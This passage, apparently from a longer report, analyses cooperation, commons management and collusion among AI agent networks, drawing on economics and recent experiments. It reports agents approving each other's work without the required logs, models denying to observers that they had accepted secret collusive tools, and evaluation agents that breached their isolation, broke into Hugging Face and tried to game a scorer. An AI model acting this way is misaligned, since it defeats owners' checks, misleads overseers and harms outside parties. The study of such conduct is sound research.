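B could still do well by renting its machines to A. A could give B the same 3 translations and 2 proofs that B got from trading and still have 11 translations and 3 proofs left. But B's income would then depend on its right to keep A off the machines, and comparative advantage doesn't protect that right. If A could seize the machines, it would keep all the output.

B is even worse off if anyone can rent more machines for, say, $1 an hour. A's software then makes a proof for about 33 cents and B's makes one for 50 cents, so B loses money at any price A would pay. B still gives up as few translations per proof as before, but that no longer helps because A isn't short of hours. Unlike a person's time, which is always limited, a network's time is limited only while computing capacity is scarce or expensive.

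B stays in the market if it has something A can't copy or rent, such as private data, a licence, a fleet of lorries or customers who trust it. The weather and logistics companies each have such assets, so the first step of the argument holds better for them than for two networks that sell only skill.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Some argue that a powerful AI system would not trade with people, because people do not trade with ants. The researcher Katja Grace (2023) replies that people could benefit from trading with ants, which could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or simply leave a house when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million could live on about $3 of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5. This trade doesn't happen because people can't tell ants what the job is or that payment will follow.

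AI networks can communicate both things to each other, so that obstacle does not apply to them. Grace adds that ants may also lack the memory and lasting identity to keep a commitment they made five minutes earlier. Some software agents could have the same problem.

She also argues that force is a poor substitute for trade, because a person who attacks an ant colony gets a little dirt but none of the cleaning the ants could have done. This is true of ants because nobody can separate their skills from their bodies, but it is less true of a network whose software a rival can copy or whose machines a rival can use. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, though she thinks people might keep niche uses for a while.

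### What makes a partner hard to leave

Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that small traditional societies hold together because their members are alike, and modern ones because their members do different jobs and need each other. He thought exchange alone was not enough, because a contract works only under rules that the two parties did not write. When specialisation grows faster than those rules, he argued, the result is conflict. This reverses part of the five-step argument, since some institutions have to exist before dependence can hold a society together.

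Agents also differ from each other less than tradespeople do. A baker can't take over from a surgeon, but many companies' agents run on the same few models, and copies of the same model have the same skills. If the logistics company has a dispute with one firm that checks contracts, it can switch to another that uses the same model. Companies therefore depend on each other mostly for the resources their owners hold.

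Keohane and Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before it can adjust, and vulnerable if it still suffers after adjusting. Suppose the weather company stops sending forecasts. The logistics company is sensitive because its routes get worse at once. But if it can connect to another forecaster within a minute, it is hardly vulnerable, and the threat of losing its partner has little effect.

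In the previous section's exchange of servers for forecasts, a company that cheated gained an extra 40. If the victim leaves and replacing it costs the cheater k, cheating is still profitable whenever k is below 40, unless other companies hear about it. Shared protocols such as A2A are meant to lower k, so they make it easier to start trading but also weaken the reason to stay honest. Raising k would restore that reason, but it would also make each company more vulnerable when the other fails.

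Mutual dependence has not always kept people at peace. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that trade and finance had made conquest unprofitable. Four years later Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other, were at war. The political scientist Dale Copeland has since argued that expected future trade matters more than present trade, because a country that expects to lose its supplies may fight to secure them. His view fits the repeated game, where players cooperate only because they may trade again. It also suggests that dependence could be less steadying in AI networks, whose owners may expect to replace a model or a supplier within months.

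### When one side needs the other more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman showed how unequal dependence gives one country power over another. By the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria took only a tiny share of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have ruined Bulgaria while barely affecting Germany. Germany could also create such dependence deliberately, for example by paying more than the world price until a small partner had no other customers.

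Suppose the two companies each gain 60 from a night's exchange. The logistics company could gain 55 from a different forecaster, but the weather company has no other source of servers. If they stop trading, the logistics company loses 5 and the weather company loses 60. The weather company will therefore keep its word, and it will also accept almost any new demand that reduces its gain by less than 60, such as a promise not to supply the logistics company's rivals. An arrangement like this can last a long time, but only the more dependent company's promises are secure.

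*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested groups of language models with unequal power over a shared fund. Four copies of one model drew from a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each agent scored a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left behind. In one version all four were equals who could take up to $30 each, while in another a "king" moved last and could take everything left.

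If all four take $15 a round, the pool stays full and each scores 20 points a round, or 240 in total. If the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it scores 25 points and the game ends. A selfish king therefore does better to wait, at least until the last round.

Among equals, five of the six models in the main comparison kept the pool going in all five runs, but with a king, four of the six lost it every time. GPT-5 survived every run among equals and none with a king, and the group's average score fell from 925 to 185. GPT-4o was the exception. In the run that Borah plots, its king took little until the final round.

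As king, GPT-4o-mini depended on the pool as much as the others did, yet it emptied the pool in the first round. Arithmetic was not the problem, because the model picked a sustainable amount on every question in a separate test.

Borah took the design from an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played in groups of four. A king's power to take the remainder damaged cooperation there too. But those people played only one round, so a human king who took everything gave up no later income, while a model that did the same could lose income from up to eleven more rounds.

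### Ostrom's conditions

A commons is a resource that anyone in a group can draw down. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that each herder on an open pasture gains by adding another animal, so the herd grows until the grass is gone. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases where this had not happened. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The local official who fined violators kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

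Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Networks of AI agents might share a pool of servers, a power reserve or an online service that limits requests, and they would meet some of these conditions far more easily than others.

| Ostrom's condition | How separate AI networks compare |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Easy on a members-only platform, hard where a new identity costs a few cents |
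| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Owners can write them, but demand may change within minutes |
| **Users help to change the rules** | Owners can do so slowly, agents only if their owners let them |
| **Monitoring of users and the resource** | Each owner's logs cover only its own systems |
| **Penalties that start small and grow** | A platform can slow an account and then suspend it, but strangers have no such power |
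| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | A platform can appoint a judge in advance |
| **Outside authorities respect the group's right to make rules** | Competition law limits what rival companies may agree |
| **Layers of organisation for large systems** | Few exist above the level of a single platform |

A platform with a contract can supply most of what is in the left-hand column. According to Reid and colleagues, any governance on the open web comes from many separate centres and leaves gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. Törbel's villagers had good reason to bother with rules because they couldn't move their pasture or change their neighbours, whereas a company that can rent its servers elsewhere has less reason to do so.

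### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models can manage a commons. It uses three mathematically equivalent resources. In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can safely take 10 tons from a full lake, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently.

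Most of the 15 models destroyed the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and in 33.3 per cent when a greedy newcomer joined after the third month. Conversation between the agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Asking them to consider what would happen if everybody took too much also helped.

Those models are now old. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found that large models, including the newer DeepSeek-V3, could sustain the lake's fish stock without the hint, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, strong models could also lead weaker ones to limit their catch. That is encouraging for networks whose AI systems have different owners, though the study tested only two mixtures, each of two models.

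*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents can build institutions. Eight models from 2025 and 2026 played a harder version of the fishery, in which each agent needed 7 tons a round and dropped out for good once it had too little. In half the groups, agents could propose laws as short programs and vote on them, and the game enforced those that passed. A group counted as surviving intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if its members had voted to expel someone.

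| Lake | Sustainable catch per round, against a need of 35 tons | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundant** | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Barely enough** | Averages 35 over the game, but falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Too little** | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

These rates can't be compared with the 2024 ones because they require that nobody starve. Each figure covers 40 runs, and the gain on the abundant lake was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Results also varied widely between models. With laws, five of the eight models survived intact in every run on that lake. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

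On the poorest lake, a group could survive by reducing its membership. Agents often proposed expelling members but then voted the proposals down. Of the 118 proposals there that named who would go, 91 would have removed at least two agents, and one of those 91 passed. Rehm then held many separate votes on a single expulsion law. Agents approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and on 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most of the agents voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they knew about it.

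Groups kept all their members more often with a shared reserve than with extended reasoning. When the group began with 100 tons in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs on the poorest lake survived, and ten of those kept all five members. With extended reasoning, 11 runs also survived, but the group expelled at least one member in each.

Cooperation also broke down under scarcity in a second experiment. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four agents a shared store of electricity, told each to keep its own supply running, and did not let them communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the store when it could refill fast enough to meet their needs, but overdrew it when it could not.

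This harmed the agents' own supply later on, and they could have avoided it by cutting back or using private batteries. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the store if they valued the next round's supply at 95 per cent of the present round's. The models behaved as if they valued future supply much less, so making them depend on the resource did not make them careful with it. However, the experiment left out conversation and rules, which were most of what Ostrom's villagers relied on.

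Elected leaders can help groups of AI agents sustain a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added candidates with competing plans to GovSim. They report that elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55.4 per cent and its survival time by 128.6 per cent.

In both experiments with voting, though, the researchers supplied the institution. Faulkner and colleagues wrote the election rules. Rehm's agents wrote their own laws, but within an existing legislature, with one program to check each proposal and another to carry it out. The results are fair evidence that some models can use institutions when resources are plentiful, but no evidence that trading networks would set up a legislature, pay for it and submit to it, which the fourth step of the argument requires.

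### Changing partners, speed and liability

A villager in Törbel would meet the same neighbours next summer, but an AI agent may exist for only one task, and its successor may know nothing of what it promised. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to get six recent models to cooperate in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The models consistently failed to cooperate in single rounds. Repeated play with the same partner helped, but cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though agents could see a new partner's record.

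Two other arrangements worked best, and neither depends on a long relationship. One was a contract that set payments for particular actions. The other was a mediator, a third party that published its plan and could act for any agent that handed over its decision.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition in which the more successful models became more common, and found that this increased cooperation under these arrangements. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists competitive selection among its risk factors because it can favour undesirable behaviour. Competition can have either effect because it favours whatever behaviour the rules make profitable.

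AI systems also differ from human societies in how fast they can act. In the energy experiment with the greatest scarcity, the store fell below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7. The owners would have most of a week to notice if each round took a day, but would find out only afterwards if each took a second. Agents can also make rules quickly, as Rehm's did every round, and acting early may matter. On the poorest lake, all seven groups that first expelled a member in the opening three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. The counts are small, and healthier groups may have acted sooner.

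No one can fine or imprison an AI agent. Its owner bears the loss if a partner leaves or a court awards damages, and the owner outlasts any one agent. The analogy with human societies therefore fits companies better than their agents. A company with a valuable partner has a reason to keep its word, but it still has to get its agents to act accordingly.

A threat to end a partnership works on someone who consistently wants it to continue, but an AI agent's apparent wish to continue can depend on a line in its instructions. In Rehm's experiment, when one added sentence mentioned duty to the community, agents on the poorest lake approved their own removal on 91 per cent of ballots. With a sentence about self-interest, they did so on 2.5 per cent. Instructions don't always produce cooperation, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that were told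 to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

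## How collusion differs from cooperation

A weather company that depends on one logistics company for servers may agree not to sell forecasts to the logistics company's rivals. The same incentives that hold their other agreements together, such as a deposit, a reputation or the prospect of future business, can hold this one together too. The two companies are cooperating, but the rivals lose access to the forecasts. Most people would call at least some deals like this collusion. Researchers, economists and courts define collusion differently, so they may disagree about whether a particular deal is collusion or ordinary business.

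### Six definitions

Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party" in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a study of simulated markets where buyers and sellers both make offers. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid say collusion is usually defined as several parties departing together from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense.

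Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) say a group colludes if its joint behaviour leaves its members better off and everyone else worse off than they would otherwise have been, whatever anyone intended. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) adopt this approach in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study teams with a shared goal and define collusion as some members coordinating to steer the team towards outcomes that conflict with that goal.

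Economists who study markets use "collusion" to mean high prices that last because sellers would punish anyone who cut them. Under competition law, collusion requires an unlawful agreement, or contact between firms that serves the same purpose. Firms that only watch and match each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion, usually break no law.

| Definition | Harm | Secrecy | Broken rule | Intent | Communication |
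|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agrawal and colleagues** | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Idowu and colleagues** | Yes | No | Yes, a rule or norm | Yes, to gain an advantage | No |
| **Foxabbott and colleagues** | Yes, and members must gain | No | No | No | No |
| **Nakamura and colleagues** | Yes, to the team's goal | No | No, but it must conflict with the team's purpose | Not for the measurement | No |
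| **Economics** | Yes, to customers | No | No | No | No, but there must be a threat of punishment |
| **Competition law** | Often presumed | No | Yes | Usually an understanding to act together | Usually some contact |

Secrecy is more useful as evidence of collusion than as part of its definition. A price agreement between two sellers costs their customers the same whether the sellers announce it or hide it. Honest companies also keep secrets, as the weather company does when it hides the most it would pay. An innocent-looking record doesn't rule out collusion either, because language models can exchange hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, as Idowu and colleagues note.

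Intent is even harder to use to distinguish collusion from cooperation. Reid and colleagues apply their caution about words like "plan" to "colluding" too, so an agent can collude in their sense without human-like intention. A model's written reasoning may contain a plan to break a rule, which is useful evidence, but many agents leave no such record. The owner's intent is easier to establish, for example when a company instructs its agent to fix prices, but a definition that required it would exclude any arrangement the agents reached without instructions.

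### When small firms buy together

Suppose ten small forecasting firms each rent a night of server time from the logistics company for $70. A night costs the company $40 to supply and is worth $100 to each buyer. The ten firms then place one joint order. The company no longer has to set up separate jobs, so its cost falls to $25 a night, and the price falls to $60. Both sides are better off. The company gains $35 a night instead of $30, and each buyer gains $40 instead of $30.

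Now suppose that the joint order saves nothing, but the ten firms are the only customers for the servers and agree that none of them will pay more than $45. The seller's gain falls from $30 to $5, and each buyer's rises by $25. This only moves money from the seller to the buyers. But on busy nights, when supplying the servers costs $50, the seller will now refuse to rent them out. Each refusal prevents a deal that would have gained the buyer and seller $50 in total.

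Collusion differs from cooperation in the harm it does, rather than in communication or secrecy, since the firms talk to each other in both cases and may do so openly. But judging harm requires choosing a baseline. If the logistics company had been the only seller and had charged $100, a joint demand for $70 would also have reduced its profit, and many people would see that as a fair response to its market power. For a similar reason, competition authorities tend to tolerate joint buying by firms with a small share of the market, since the sellers can find other buyers.

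Defining collusion by harm to outsiders alone would also include too much. When the weather company wins the logistics company's business, the two companies cooperate and both gain, while a rival forecaster loses a customer. This isn't collusion, because markets exist partly to let buyers choose between suppliers. A definition based on results needs to specify which losses the setting is supposed to allow.

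### When agents make peace

In Anthropic's experiment with three agents that had to convert the same software into different languages, many of the agents stopped fighting and asked a human to decide. They coordinated but returned the decision to someone with the authority to make it, and the users lost nothing they were entitled to.

Some of the agents held contests, after which the losers abandoned their users' instructions. These contests are harder to classify. A definition of collusion that requires secrecy would miss them whenever the agents agreed openly. A definition based on gains and losses depends on who counts as a member of the group. The agents have no money of their own to win, and two of the three users lost.

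Agents can collude against the people they represent as well as against outsiders. For example, two lawyers on opposite sides of a case would betray their clients if they settled it to save themselves work. The contests resemble the lawyers' settlement more than a price-fixing cartel, which harms outsiders.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose two weather companies use the same language model to set prices and give it similar instructions and the same public data. Both agents price a set of forecasts at $90. The agents have never exchanged a message, and neither considers the other's price. Customers pay the same as they would if the companies had agreed on the price.

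This is a realistic possibility. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites earlier research in which models from the same family were more likely to make the same choice when they could not communicate. A test based only on results would treat the two companies as a colluding group. It would be hard to establish an agreement between them under competition law, and an economist would ask what would happen if one company cut its price.

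An experiment could answer that question. If one agent's price falls to $60 and the other's stays at $90 for the same reasons as before, the two were making similar decisions separately. If the second agent responds, their choices are connected, and the kind of response shows whether that connection might keep prices high. The distinction also affects the remedy. If the agents never used messages, blocking messages between the companies would not change their prices, but using a different model at one company might.

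In an intermediate case, an agent that knows its rival runs the same model could choose $90 because it expects the rival to reason the same way and choose $90 too. The agents would then be coordinating without contact, and their prices alone would look the same as a coincidence.

The definition of collusion that best fits these cases is coordination among some parties that harms others and that the rules or purpose of the setting forbid. It covers the ten buyers who squeeze their only seller if the market is meant to make buyers compete, but not the joint order that saves everyone money. It excludes two copies that happen to make similar choices, although their customers may still need protection. Secrecy, messages and written plans are useful signs of collusion, but collusion can occur without them.

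### Approvals that are accurate but unchecked

Companies that trade need to check each other's work, and they may give that job to AI agents. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (September 2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang report an experiment in which such checks broke down. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's design and uses the same environment for its own tests.

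Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember what happened in earlier ones. Each episode has the same steps:

1. Each agent completes a task of its own, such as analysing code or searching for data. The system keeps a raw log of the tools it used.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
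4. The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the work, and each agent learns whether its verdict was right.
5. Each agent writes a private note about the result, which stays in its memory.

An agent can send about 1,000 characters in an episode, but the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so the rule only allows agents to reject their partner's work. Most of that work is correct, though. If an agent's partner is right 87 per cent of the time, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, two agents that always follow the rule earn an average of 2.6 points an episode, while two that always accept earn 17.4. The agents were instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so the rule was supposed to come first.

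Across ten models, pairs accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6 per cent of the sequences. The practice became the norm in 79 per cent of sequences, and 66 per cent of all episodes ended with both agents accepting, according to a Polish newspaper report on the study, Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują* (2026). On ten of the fifty sequences, which Luo and colleagues scored separately, the models' rates ranged from 14 per cent of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks correctly but colluded in 82 per cent of episodes.

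The agents followed the rule at first, then drifted away from it. An agent would reject sound work, learn that its verdict was wrong, and write a note that relaxed the rule. Before they first accepted work without the log, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 and all 100 running on Claude Opus 4.6 had written such a note.

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways that pairs of agents came to approve each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to do so in 90 per cent of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, most commonly one agent accepted first and the other followed once it saw the reward. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually relaxed the rule separately, without discussing it. This last pattern resembles the case of two copies making the same choice, since both agents in each pair ran on the same model. A legal test based on whether there was an agreement would treat the three patterns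 very differently, although the approvals were the same.

A change to the reward gives some evidence about why the agents broke the rule. When the experiment rewarded agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. An agent acting only to gain points should have accepted even more often. Rzeczpospolita's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. This is plausible, but it rests on the result for one model.

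### Whether unchecked approval is collusion

Most of the approvals were accurate, which makes the harm easy to overlook. In Luo and colleagues' run with Qwen3.6-27B, about 13 per cent of the work was faulty, and the agents accepted roughly four-fifths of that faulty work. These checks would have given an owner little protection against a bad result. Accepting work also implies that the reviewer has read the log, so even a correct approval is misleading if the reviewer hasn't read it.

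Whether the pair damaged the joint goal depends on what the goal was. If the goal was accurate verdicts, the rule-followers did worse, with 2.6 points against 17.4. If it was verified work, the colluding pairs produced none. Owners usually add a check because they can't tell in advance which results are faulty, so verified work is closer to the purpose of the arrangement. By that standard, the conduct counts as collusion, at least where the agents coordinated.

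The strongest objection is that nobody could have satisfied the rule, and a sensible employee might also ignore an instruction that made all work unacceptable. But the rule allowed an employee to reject the work and explain why, leaving the owner to fix the procedure.

Cahyono's experiments support part of the objection. He took pairs of agents that had already begun to collude, saved their histories and resumed each one under different conditions. When he told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and made one partner's work faulty, the other agent accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This suggests the agents were still able and willing to check each other's work as soon as the rule became workable.

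Ending the reward alone was much less effective. Cahyono told some pairs that the reward had ended, so they had nothing left to gain from acceptance. GPT-6-Luna pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56 per cent of episodes, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in all of them. Pairs that had started with an open agreement were no quicker to stop. When Cahyono ended the reward and also erased both agents' memories, collusion ended in every case.

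He also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one. Without a reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. Since it no longer got anything in return, this looks more like a habit than an agreement, which should weaken when the other side stops keeping it. The partner had some influence, though, because two of the three models accepted unverified work less often with a newcomer than with their old partner.

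With the reward still in place, the newcomers also learned to accept. Even when they ran on a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, so companies could not rely on mixing models to prevent it.

### Why a fine for bad approvals may not work

A company might try to restore the check by adding a penalty for approving faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose a correct approval earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1 + λ, where λ is the extra penalty. A rejection earns 1 if the work is faulty and costs 1 if it is sound. If the partner's work is right with probability p, blind approval pays better than rejection whenever

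λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

To make rejection the better choice for the reviewer, the penalty has to be more than about 11 when p is 0.87 and more than 36 when p is 0.95. As the partner improves, the reviewer has less reason to follow the rule, so the owner has to keep increasing the penalty.

Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards that depended on the evidence. Without the complete log, the model lost 1 point for accepting and nothing for rejecting. With the log, it gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for an incorrect one. Rejecting is therefore always better when the log is missing, however reliable the partner is, but an agent can score higher by obtaining the log and checking it.

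After training on 192 interactions, Qwen3.6-27B colluded in 1 per cent of episodes on new sequences, down from 65 per cent. Its success at its own tasks barely changed. It still accepted about 92 per cent of the time when the complete log arrived, so it had not learned to reject everything. The training also worked when the partner was untrained, which matters for companies that can train only their own agents. The method needs a reliable way to check that the evidence has arrived, so it does not suit rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. Luo and colleagues trained and tested the model in only one environment, with one evidence rule, so it may not follow other rules as well.

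### Measuring what a coalition costs its team

In the long-horizon study, researchers could identify collusion when agents broke a rule. Many teams have a goal but no such rule, and Nakamura and colleagues designed Colosseum for that case. Its agents divide work in simulated settings such as hospital transfers, software jobs and meetings. They discuss their plans before choosing their actions, and the team earns points for the combined result.

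Regret is the gap between the best result and the actual one. Let F(x) be the team's score for a set of actions x, and let x* be the best set. A coalition colludes to the degree Δ if its choices reduce the score by at least Δ:

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ.

If the best plan would earn the team 40 points and the coalition's choices earn it 30, the regret is 10. Agents rarely find the best plan even when they try, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues compare the team's result with what the same kind of team achieves in normal operation.

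A drop in the team's score could come from incompetence as well as collusion, so Nakamura and colleagues calculate a coalition advantage, which shows who bears the loss. An agent's regret is the extra it could have earned by changing its action while everyone else's stayed the same. If each coalition member has a regret of 0 and each of the other agents has a regret of 4, the coalition advantage is 4. Another language model reads the agents' messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

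In the main experiment, two agents in a team received a private channel with no suggestion that they should misuse it. In 11 of 19 models, the pair had a larger advantage over the rest of the team than it did when the team had only a public channel. The messages looked clearly more collusive, by at least one point on the scale, in only two models. When the pair was instructed to maximise its own joint reward, its advantage was larger in 15 models, and its messages were clearly more collusive in 15.

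Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude without being prompted to, but 11 out of 19 is weak support for that. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would move up about a third of the time. The result when models were instructed to favour the pair, 15 out of 19, is much harder to attribute to chance. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, which may have helped them coordinate better, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra conversation.

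Some agents planned collusion in their messages but then chose actions that did not carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". They suggest that the agents may have coordinated badly, lacked any action that would have worked, or run into safeguards. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims fairly reliably. Coalitions of only department agents often failed because they had fewer ways to affect the outcome.

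A definition of collusion based on results would exclude a failed plan, whereas competition law in many countries can punish an agreement to fix prices even if the firms never carry it out. The law's approach also makes sense for monitoring AI agents, because a failed plan gives the owner a warning that the score does not, even though it hasn't harmed anyone yet. Someone who read only the conversation would miss the reverse case, in which a pair of agents gains an advantage while its messages look harmless.

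These measurements require a known goal and a known coalition, which separate companies often lack. The weather and logistics companies have two goals that partly conflict, and an observer might not know which agents were working together. Most of Colosseum's teams also consisted of copies of one model, so some of the coordination may have come from similar reasoning.

### When agents accept an unfair advantage

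Zeng and Rudzicz studied an earlier decision, whether an agent would accept the means to collude. They placed four agents in a game and offered one of them a private channel or a secret hint about strategy. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner agreed too.

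Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But when the tools were described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hint 90 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100 per cent of the time and the hint 49 per cent. Their refusals had depended on the tools being described as unfair, and someone who wanted two agents to collude would have no reason to describe them that way.

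The effect of wording persisted in newer models.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz ran the games with four small, older models. In a bluffing game, players could challenge a claim they thought was false. After two agents obtained a private channel, their rate of challenges fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, and their average score rose from about 10 to about 32 points a game. In nearly three-quarters of their private messages, they promised not to challenge each other. In a second game, players had to clean a river to keep an orchard productive. After an alliance formed, players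 outside it earned almost nothing.

It is less clear whether accepting the tool was already collusion. No agents had yet coordinated and no player had lost a point. The standard offer also said that the tool came from the game's designer, so an agent could reasonably have inferred that the rules allowed it. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the designer from the description, GPT-4.1 accepted the tool only 52 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B never did, although most of the other models that had accepted it still did. A secret tool that harms other players is objectionable in a fair contest but ordinary in a game where secret alliances are part of the fun. Companies that want their agents to refuse such offers will have to tell them which kind of setting they are in.

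They will also need records of what the agents accepted. Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool, without telling them to hide anything. In 72 of 456 cases involving the collusive tools, the model denied accepting a tool that the system had recorded it accepting, and in 65 of those it had kept the tool. Almost all the denials came when the observer could see only the agent's own report. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied acceptance in that condition, but it also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials are poor evidence of guilt. Claude Opus 5 never denied acceptance.

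### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents were involved, according to Luo and colleagues. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but they set up a shared message board and coordinated the intrusion. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. It found that the agents were trying to make the evaluation's scoring program mark impossible tasks as passed.

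No human directed the intrusion. OpenAI's own list of causes includes unauthorised communication and agents that took on goals from one another.

The incident meets most of the definitions because the agents communicated and acted together, broke the rule that kept them apart, and harmed a company outside the evaluation. It is also much stronger evidence than games provide that agents can coordinate against their owner's wishes on a real system, and in groups far larger than the pairs in most experiments.

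All the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, so the incident does not show whether agents with competing owners would trust each other enough to do the same, or how they would divide any gains. Having a single owner also made the incident easier to investigate and stop than if the agents had belonged to several companies.

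## When AI sellers keep prices high, and whether anyone enforces it

Two companies that sell weather forecasts to the same customers would earn more if both charged a high price, but either could earn even more by slightly undercutting the other and taking most of the customers. Economists count high prices as collusion only if the sellers avoid undercutting each other because of how they expect each other to react. Several studies report that AI sellers keep prices high, but few have tested whether the sellers would react if one undercut the others.

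### When collusion pays

Suppose two companies each earn 6 a month when they compete (N) and 10 when they collude by both charging the high price (C). A company that cheats by undercutting the other for a month earns 15 that month (D), and then both permanently return to the competitive price.

The choice depends on patience, written δ, which is how much a profit of 1 next month is worth today. As in the repeated game, a company that keeps colluding gets C/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets D this month and N in every later month, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good when

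C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ D − δ(D − N), and therefore

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With profits of 15, 10 and 6, the threshold is 5/9, or about 0.56. The same formula gives the threshold of one third in the nightly exchange of servers for forecasts, where cheating was worth 3, cooperating 2 and withholding 0.

The threat works only if the other company notices the cheat. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that detects a cheat with probability ρ:

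δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

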